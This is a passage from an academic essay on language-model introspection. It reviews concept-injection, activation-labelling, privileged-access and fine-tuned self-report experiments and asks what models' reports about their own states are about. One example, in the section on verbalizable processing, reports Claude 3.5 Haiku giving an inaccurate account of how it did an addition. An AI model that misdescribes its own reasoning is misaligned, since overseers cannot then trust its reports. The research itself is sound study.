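| Situation | "A researcher added a vector" | "I am representing bread" | "My state does not fit the text" | "My activations are large" | "The text is odd" |
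|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread vector, conversation about something else | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| The same, with activations scaled back to their usual size | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
| Bread vector, added while the model reads a bread recipe | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| Prompt insists on bread, no vector | Inaccurate | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Accurate |

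The last row depends on what "an unusual state" means. Lindsey suggests that the model checks whether its representations fit the rest of the context. A bread state fits a prompt that demands bread, so a detector of this kind should not activate in the gaslight condition. Singh and colleagues use a looser notion, which counts a state as unusual if it differs enough from those in typical conversations. Their results fit the looser notion better, at least for the models they tested.

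They also fit the content "the text is odd", which is about the world, not the model. In one of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the model's first reply in the conversation was a stray word such as "Bread." instead of "Ok." This made the text visibly odd, yet neither model claimed to detect an injection unless there was one. That is some evidence against "the text is odd", though one stray word is much less odd than twenty sentences about an obsession.

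### The origin of a state and the state itself

The three-way results count against the first content in the table, that a researcher added a vector, but the models' reports could still be about their inner states. The injection is a cause of F, so it lies beyond F on the causal chain, as the wall lies beyond the percept. A monitor of F should come on whenever F occurs, whatever caused it. If an injection and a prompt both produce a bread state, the monitor will respond to both, and a model relying on it will not be able to tell them apart. This failure shows that the report does not track where F came from, but leaves open whether it tracks F.

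Singh and colleagues accept this, and in a note they distinguish second-order representation from source monitoring, which here means telling whether a signal came from the input or from an intervention. They write that a genuine monitor could represent the content of its states while being unaware of their origin. A system might also recognise injections by some characteristic trace without representing its own states as such, so passing their test would not show that a model has second-order representation. They object to the claim that models are aware of *interventions*, which a phrase like "steering awareness" suggests.

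The argument is sound, but it helps defenders of introspection less than it might seem to, because it assumes that the prompt and the injection produce the same F. They may not, since a model that reads an order to talk about bread presumably represents the order as well as the bread. A monitor sensitive to this difference could have distinguished the two conditions without tracking where F came from. The failure to distinguish them is therefore some evidence against a detailed monitor of F, though not against a crude one.

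More importantly, results can leave a possibility open without being evidence for it. Suppose M means "the text is odd". An injected bread state resembles the state that an out-of-place remark about bread would cause, so M comes on by mistake, as a detector of red walls might during a hallucination. This account fits the three-way results as well as the account on which M monitors F. To support the second account, we would need a reason to say that M is correct after an injection.

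Injection also complicates the problem in a way that perception does not, because the experimenter adds the vector to the activations themselves. What the injection leaves behind is therefore part of F, not only an earlier cause of it. If injections push activations outside the range that any text could produce, a monitor of F could pass the three-way test just by detecting that F was outside this range. "This state came from an injection" and "no text could have put me in this state" would then be accurate on the same trials.

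### Testing the norm detector

Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that would be stronger than accurate reports, though still defeasible. The detector should generalise in a way that suits its supposed content, other processes should use it as information about the model's own processing, and its content should be separable from the cue that sets it off. Their example of a detector that falls short is the rule mentioned at the start, which reports an alteration whenever a state's norm is high.

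The norm is the length of the list of activations, considered as an arrow. After an injection it is given by

|h + αv|² = |h|² + 2α(h · v) + α²|v|²,

where h · v is positive if the vector points roughly the same way as the activations and negative if it points roughly the opposite way. Suppose the activations have length 100 and the injected arrow αv has length 50. If the two are at right angles, the new length is about 112, and a detector with a threshold of 110 comes on. If the injected arrow points slightly backwards, at a cosine of −0.25, the length stays at exactly 100 and the detector misses the injection.

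The norm detector therefore generalises badly if it represents abnormal processing, since it could miss even an alteration that severely disrupted the model. It would generalise perfectly if it represented the norm, and that narrow content may be all we should attribute to it. It also only prints a sentence, so there is no downstream use to explain.

The detectors in real models do better than this in some respects. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 could detect concept vectors at strength 2, but detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then only 9 out of 100. A random vector in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the activations, so these injections should have raised the norm considerably. The model therefore cannot be relying only on the norm at the injected layer. The norm at later layers might still matter, because those layers might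 amplify concept vectors more than random ones. Macar and colleagues also report that vector length does not explain why Gemma detects some concepts and misses others.

Detection still generalises unevenly across concepts. Gemma detected *garlic* in every trial and *silk* in none, and it never detected 63 of the 500 concepts. These differences are hard to explain if the model has a general representation of abnormal processing, unless a *silk* vector disturbs the model much less than a *garlic* vector does.

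There is less evidence that later processing uses the monitoring state. In one trial, after the concept *ocean* was injected, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. A useful monitor would presumably have helped the model keep the ocean out of its answer.

Lindsey's most interesting evidence of use comes from an experiment in which he inserted a word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually apologised and said the word was an accident. When he had injected the concept *bread* before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect. The model seems to use an earlier state to judge its own output, and the injection leads it to the wrong verdict. Use of this kind could give a state content about an earlier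 intention. But the model might instead be judging only whether "bread" fits the preceding context, with the injection counting as part of that context. The effect was also strongest at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injections, so it probably depends on a different mechanism.

The last kind of evidence needs adjustment before it bears on distality. Singh and colleagues suggest comparing cases of high norm without an injection and injection without high norm. A detector that followed the injection in both cases would not be relying on high norm as a cue, but it would be tracking the *origin* of F rather than F itself. To separate F from the injection, an experimenter could add a vector at one layer and subtract it at the next, leaving almost nothing for later layers to detect. A monitor of F should then stay off, while a monitor of injections, if one were possible,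 should come on.

F also has to vary independently of the relays, and Macar and colleagues have already come close to arranging this. They copied the gates' values from injected trials into runs with no injection, and the model claimed to detect an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. This corresponds to the case in which a relay fires by itself. The claim is false as an English sentence, but whether the state behind it is mistaken depends on whether that state is about F or about activity in the layers just before it.

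To settle that, we would have to know what the state is for, and the models' training gives some indication. Lindsey points out that his models never encountered an injection during training, so the mechanism must have developed for another purpose. Macar and colleagues found that in one family of models the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Pairs about any one of several subjects, including code and mathematics, were enough to produce it to some degree. On a theory like Millikan's or Papineau's, nothing in that history could make the state about injections. The state might have helped a model detect when its usual "no" was the wrong answer. If so, its content would concern the question and not the model's own activations.

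## Language models reporting their activations and decision weights

An injected thought is a state the model would not otherwise be in. Researchers have also asked models about states that occur in ordinary use, such as how strongly a model represents a particular answer, or how much weight it gives to price when it chooses a flat. A model can't answer these questions just by detecting that something is unusual. However, ordinary states come from the text, so a model may work out the right report from the text alone.

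### Labels computed from activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They gave models from the Llama and Qwen families short first-person descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens to get a single list h, and computed

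w · h,

where w is a fixed direction in activation space. Sentences with a high result received one label and sentences with a low result another. The model then saw a series of sentences with their labels and had to supply the label for a new one.

In one version of the task, w was the direction that best separated the moral sentences from the immoral ones. In the others, w was a principal component, one of the directions along which the activations vary most. The models improved as they saw more examples. They did best with the moral direction, and among the principal components, they did better with those that accounted for more of the variation. But they still fell well short of an ideal observer of the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their own activity.

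Here the sentence (or what it describes) is O, the activation along w is F, and M is whatever state determines the model's answer. M could mean "my activation along this direction is high" or "this sentence describes something wrong". With the moral direction, these are usually both true or both false, because the researchers chose w for that purpose.

Singh and colleagues tested how much of this success the text could explain. For the moral direction, they randomly shuffled the moral labels before looking for w. The resulting direction is arbitrary, but the model still has a definite activation along it, which a good enough monitor could report. Accuracy fell to near what a model would get by always giving the more common label. For the principal components, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Given the same number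 of examples as the models, the probes predicted the labels about as well or better.

The probes show that a model could succeed without any access to its later activations. The shuffling is less decisive. A person might be able to tell that a wall looks red to her without being able to report whether an arbitrary weighted sum of firing rates in her visual cortex was above average. Similarly, if a model has a monitor, it presumably represents states that matter to the model's other tasks, and a random direction is unlikely to be one of them. So the models' failure is compatible with a limited monitor, although it removes the main reason to think they have one.

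The sentences a model misjudges don't settle whether its answers are about its activations or about the sentences. Suppose a sentence describes something wrong, but the model's activation is on the moral side of the line. An answer that followed the activation would not match the facts about the sentence, but we should expect the same mismatch if the answer were about the sentence. Someone who sees a grey wall as red will say that it is red. Her mistake comes from her perception, but her statement is about the wall. Singh and colleagues make a related point about sentiment analysis, where a model uses its inner states to classify a review as positive or negative, and no one calls this introspection.

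### Predicting which answer will dominate

The labels in Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, depend on a conflict between two answers. For example, a prompt might claim that Fiat made a car that Nissan actually made, and then ask who made it. As the model reasoned towards an answer, the researchers copied its activations into a separate run of the same model that was describing an unspecified thing, and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Nissan or Fiat. They defined the dominance of an answer b during a response g as

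BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| × L)) × Σ ψ(h, b),

where |g| is the number of tokens in the response, L is the number of layers, and the sum covers the activations h at every token and layer. ψ is 1 if b appears in the text that h produces and 0 if it doesn't. If "Fiat" appears for 30 out of 100 lists of activations, its dominance is 0.3.

The researchers sorted these scores into low, middle and high, showed a model 30 labelled questions, and asked it to label the rest. Gemma-3-27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model labelled 42% to 54% of factual questions correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing. On puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma scored 39% to 43% and Llama only 34% to 35%.

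It is unclear what these reports could be monitoring. The researchers measured dominance while the model worked towards an answer, but in the labelling task they told it to give a label instead of an answer. The reasoning that the label describes never takes place in that run, so it cannot have caused the report. At most, the model predicts how strongly it would represent Fiat if it answered the question. A person can similarly predict that she will be nervous before a speech without being nervous now.

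Singh and colleagues also gave probes only two names from each question. This is how often the probes and the models chose the right label for factual questions.

| Label to predict | The model itself | Probe given the subject and the false answer | Probe given the true and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: dominance of the true answer | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama: dominance of the false answer | 54% | 55% | 57% |
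| Gemma: dominance of the true answer | 48% | 57% | 55% |
| Gemma: dominance of the false answer | 42% | 50% | 48% |

They suspect that the probes rely on something simple, such as how common a name is, since models recall facts about common things more reliably. The probes also seem to have had more examples to learn from, because Singh and colleagues trained them on half of a set of 900 before balancing the three labels. So the comparison shows that the names carry the information, but the models may not have extracted it the way the probes did.

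Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues have a better argument for monitoring, because they also injected a state that represented the false answer while leaving the text unchanged. On factual questions, Gemma then labelled the false answer's dominance "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and the true answer's dominance "high" in 23%, down from 35%. A model that used only the text would have given the same labels as before.

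The injection changes the labels, which shows that they depend on an inner state. Singh and colleagues reply that the model might be computing something about the two names, and that the injection disturbs this computation. In that case, the monitoring state M could mean something like "Fiat is a well-known name", and the injection would make it wrong, as a hallucination makes a detector of red walls wrong. If M instead means "I lean towards Fiat", it may be right, but the labels would change in the same way.

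### How private a state has to be

A report shows privileged access only if it depends on inner states in a way that the input alone could not supply. Taken literally, this requirement rules out every report about ordinary processing, because the text and the parameters together determine the model's activations, and anyone with a copy of the model could compute any of these labels from the text. A useful requirement therefore has to limit what an outsider can do.

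Song and colleagues propose such a limit in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). As Singh and colleagues describe it, a model's reports must be more reliable than those of any process that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. The proposal targets Comsa and Shanahan's looser definition, from *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires only a causal connection between the state and the report.

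Song and colleagues asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks the next token. High temperatures tend to produce strange sentences, so a model can guess its temperature from its output, but so can anyone else who reads it. In their test, models judged the temperature of their own output no better than chance, and no better than other models did. In principle a model has an advantage, since it could compare each word with the probability it would itself have given that word, but the models apparently did not use this advantage.

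In an earlier experiment, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model did better, which suggests that it had information the second lacked, but it may have got this information by simulating its answer. Suppose someone asks a model whether the animal it would name begins with a vowel. The model could arrive internally at "otter", check the first letter, and say yes. Another model might not know that the answer would be "otter". But a state that means "'otter' begins with a vowel" is about a word rather than about one of the model's own states.

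Singh and colleagues conclude that simulation gives a model privileged access without second-order computation. That seems right, although the experiment does not rule out that the model also represents "otter" *as* the answer it would give. Comparisons between models need care too, because two similar models will predict each other well without introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore controls for how similar the models' internal predictions are.

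Privileged access concerns how a model gets its information, not what the information is about. For example, the only witness to a burglary knows things nobody else knows, but her testimony is still about the burglary.

### Learning Macbeth's taste in flats

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made it much harder to guess the right report from the prompt. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which means that they trained them further on a narrow set of examples. The examples were choices by 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, and the character always chose the option with the higher total

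ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅,

where the ω's are the weights and the o's are the values of the option's attributes on a common scale. The models saw 50 choices per character but never saw the weights.

Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights it was using. The estimated weights correlated with the random weights at r = .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without stating a choice. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at r = .54 and .50, accounting for about 29% and 25% of the variation. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only .10 and −.01, so common sense about what people want explains very little of the result.

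The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to .74 and .75. For 100 new characters whose choices the models had never been shown, the correlations rose from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. Common sense could help with these new characters, because a general assumption that people like cheap cereal might affect both a model's choices and its reports. That may explain why the correlations started fairly high, but it does not explain why they rose.

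Simulating an answer is also a less likely explanation here than in Binder and colleagues' experiment. A single simulated choice between two flats shows only which flat the model prefers, which is not enough to work out five weights. It is less clear whether the models have *privileged* access. They do far better than someone who sees only the prompt, but someone who could see the model's choices could estimate its weights with a simple regression, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and this takes far less computation than running GPT-4o. On Song and colleagues' criterion, whether the access is privileged therefore depends on what evidence the third party has.

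### Three things the reported weights could describe

Suppose the reports do concern something inside the model. There are still three candidates:

- The computation now running, which is how much weight the model gives each attribute as it considers this choice.
- A lasting disposition, which is how the model tends to choose for Macbeth.
- A stored fact about that disposition, such as a record that ceiling height comes first.

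*Introspection Adapters* (2026) similarly distinguishes reports of current states from reports of learned traits. Plunkett and colleagues measured the model's decision weights from its choices in other conversations, so their correlations show that its reports agree with its disposition, but not that it was using those weights, or any decision weights, while it wrote the reports.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. They point out that fine-tuning on the choices may also have made the models tend to report accurately without introspecting. The training examples would then have caused the choices and the reports through separate pathways, so the reports would match the disposition behind the choices but would not depend on it.

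The reports could also be about Macbeth, since the prompts asked the model to imagine being him. Someone who had read about 50 of his purchases could learn what he likes, and her report of it would be about him, not about her own habits.

One could check this with the existing data, because the models did not copy Macbeth's weights perfectly. If GPT-4o's reports depended only on the weights it uses, they should correlate with Macbeth's original weights at about .54 × .84 = .45. If they depended only on what it had learned about Macbeth's weights, that correlation should be about .54 / .84 = .64. The test is imperfect because the weights in use are estimated from 50 choices, and errors in those estimates would make the reports seem closer to Macbeth's weights than to the model's own. But a correlation near .45 would be good evidence that the reports are not just about Macbeth.

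### What training gives a report to be about

On function-based theories of content (teleosemantics), what a model's reports are about depends on what training shaped them to match. Ordinary text prediction gives only weak reason to think they are about inner states, because it trains the model to match what a person wrote, whatever the model's activations were. For example, people who choose the cheaper flat often say that price mattered most, and a model can learn to write this without tracking its inner states. Tracking an inner state might help the model predict the text, but a theorist would have to show that it did.

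In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B to report concepts injected into its activations. In some training examples, he injected one of 40 concepts at a single token at the end of the prompt, and the correct response was to report detecting an injected thought and name the concept. In examples with no injection, the correct response was to deny detecting one. He used worked examples instead of rewards, but either method favours reports that match an inner state.

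Rivera tested the model on 20 concepts that it had not seen in training. Before training, the model detected an injection in 1.2% of trials and falsely reported one in 6.7% of trials without an injection. The table shows the results after training.

| Strength of the injection | Detected an injection | Also named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 85% |
| 60 | 95% | 75% |
| 80 | 95% | 65% |
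| 100 | 95% | 55% |

Rivera's model made no false reports in 60 trials without an injection. Unlike the untrained models discussed earlier, it was trained with injections, so its reports could be about them on a theory that bases content on training. The training also required the model to name the injected concept, which makes its reports better candidates for being about the *content* of another state, as Shea's test requires.

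Rivera does not claim that the model represents its own state as such, and suggests that the model may only be matching patterns in its activations. The training is also compatible with the simpler mechanism proposed for untrained models, in which a disturbance makes the model claim to have detected something and the injected vector then pushes it to name the concept.

Training can also give a report the wrong target or leave its target open. In Rivera's examples, "there was an injection" and "something disturbed my activations" were true in the same trials, so a theory based on function gives no reason to choose between them. Plunkett and colleagues deliberately trained their models to report the random weights rather than the weights in use, so that the models could not improve just by learning how common sense had distorted their choices. As a result, wherever the two sets differed, training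 favoured a report that was true of Macbeth but false of the model.

A control experiment could count more directly against an inner target. Researchers could repeat Plunkett and colleagues' report training with the weights randomly reassigned among the characters. If the correlations for the other characters rose just as much, the improvement would have come from practice with the report format, not from any match between the reports and something inside the model. A function-based theory would then lose its reason to posit an inner target.

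Researchers can also design the training to rule out simpler explanations. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) finds that in Llama-3.1-8B, an injection makes "yes" more likely almost regardless of the question. Its effect on the question about injections correlated at .999 with its effect on a question whose answer was no. The researchers therefore trained small models to say *which sentence* had received the injection. A general push towards "yes" does not help with this task, so success is stronger evidence that the report is about a particular inner event.

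### Processing and the part of it that models can put into words

Even a report about an internal state may cover little of the processing that led to that state. Ji-An and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model reached the right answer partly through a mechanism for sums near 92, but when asked how, it described steps it had not used.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests a reason. The researchers looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations at one token affects the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

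J = average of ∂h(final layer, same or later token) / ∂h(this layer, this token).

Combining J with the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives one direction per word. A strong activation along the direction for "soccer" means the model is disposed to output "soccer" if an occasion arises. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that one can build from a few of these directions.

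When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" was active in the J-space just before it answered. When they replaced "soccer" with "rugby", the model said "Rugby". They also split ordinary concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

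Some of this follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. The tests on tasks that use the same information in other ways are more informative. In one, the model read text with lines of a certain width, and it could both state the width and continue the text with line breaks in the right place. When the researchers replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties within the J-space, the width it stated changed from 46 to 65, but the model kept breaking the lines in the same place.

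The model has a count that controls the line breaks (F) and a state it can put into words (R), and its report follows R. This is the case in which the relay fires by itself. The answer "65" is still best understood as a mistake about the line, not as a description of the relay's summary of earlier processing. The researchers had asked how long the *line* was, and a summary that exists to answer such questions is a summary of the text.

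The J-space also holds intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. When one prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" became active in the J-space although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. If the model then reported thinking of a spider, it would be describing a step that led to its answer. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says that the model still interacted normally when researchers blocked its J-space, but lost its higher-order functions. It seems that the model can report earlier processing that passed through the J-space, but that its reports on much of the rest rely on a summary it produces when asked.

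One could test decision weights in the same way, by replacing "price" with "size" in the J-space while a model chooses a flat and explains its choice. If the explanation changed and the choice did not, the explanation would depend on a summary that did not affect the choice.

### "I weighted price most heavily"

Suppose a model choosing between two flats gives price a weight of −80 and size a weight of +60. Flat A scores 0.5 for price and 0.2 for size, and flat B scores 0.6 and 0.9. The totals are −28 for A and +6 for B, so the model chooses B and reports, "I weighted price most heavily." This is true of the weights, but size made more difference to the choice. Size put B 42 points ahead of A, and price reduced that lead by 8.

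The English sentence means the same whatever caused the model to produce it, but the state behind it could represent different things. If that state concerns only the text, it might represent "people who choose between flats usually care most about price". A researcher could test this by showing the same conversation to another model and asking what mattered most to the first one. If the second model answered as accurately as the first over many such cases, there would be no reason to think that the first was using anything but the text.

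If the first model did better, the three inner targets would still be possible. The table assumes that the model says the sentence in every row.

| What the researcher does | "Price has the most weight in this choice" | "I usually give price the most weight" | "My stored record puts price first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Alters the activations so that size has the most weight in this choice only | Inaccurate | Accurate | Accurate |
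| Retrains the model on choices that put size first, without changing the record | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| Changes the record to put size first, without changing the choices | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |

Each row also describes an experiment in which the researcher checks whether the model *stops* saying the sentence. If altering a single choice makes the model say "size", the report depends on the computation now running. If only retraining does this, the report depends on the disposition, and if only changing the record does, it depends on the record.

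Changing the record without also changing the disposition may be difficult. Lederman and Mahowald cite Bozoukov and colleagues, who studied models that describe their own learned tendencies and found that a single vector can capture the process. A researcher could add such a vector for price. If it changed the model's choices as well as its reports, the record and the disposition might be the same state, and the last two rows would not be separate experiments.

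Suppose, though, that the record is separate and that the report follows it. The report could be about the record itself, or the record could be a relay that carries information about how the model chooses. A researcher could test this by showing the model a list of its own recent choices in which size clearly mattered most. If the model then revised the record to fit those choices, and used the revised record to predict what it would choose next, the record would be serving as a description of the model's disposition. The earlier report, "I weighted price most heavily", would then have been a mistake about how the model chooses, even though it matched the record.
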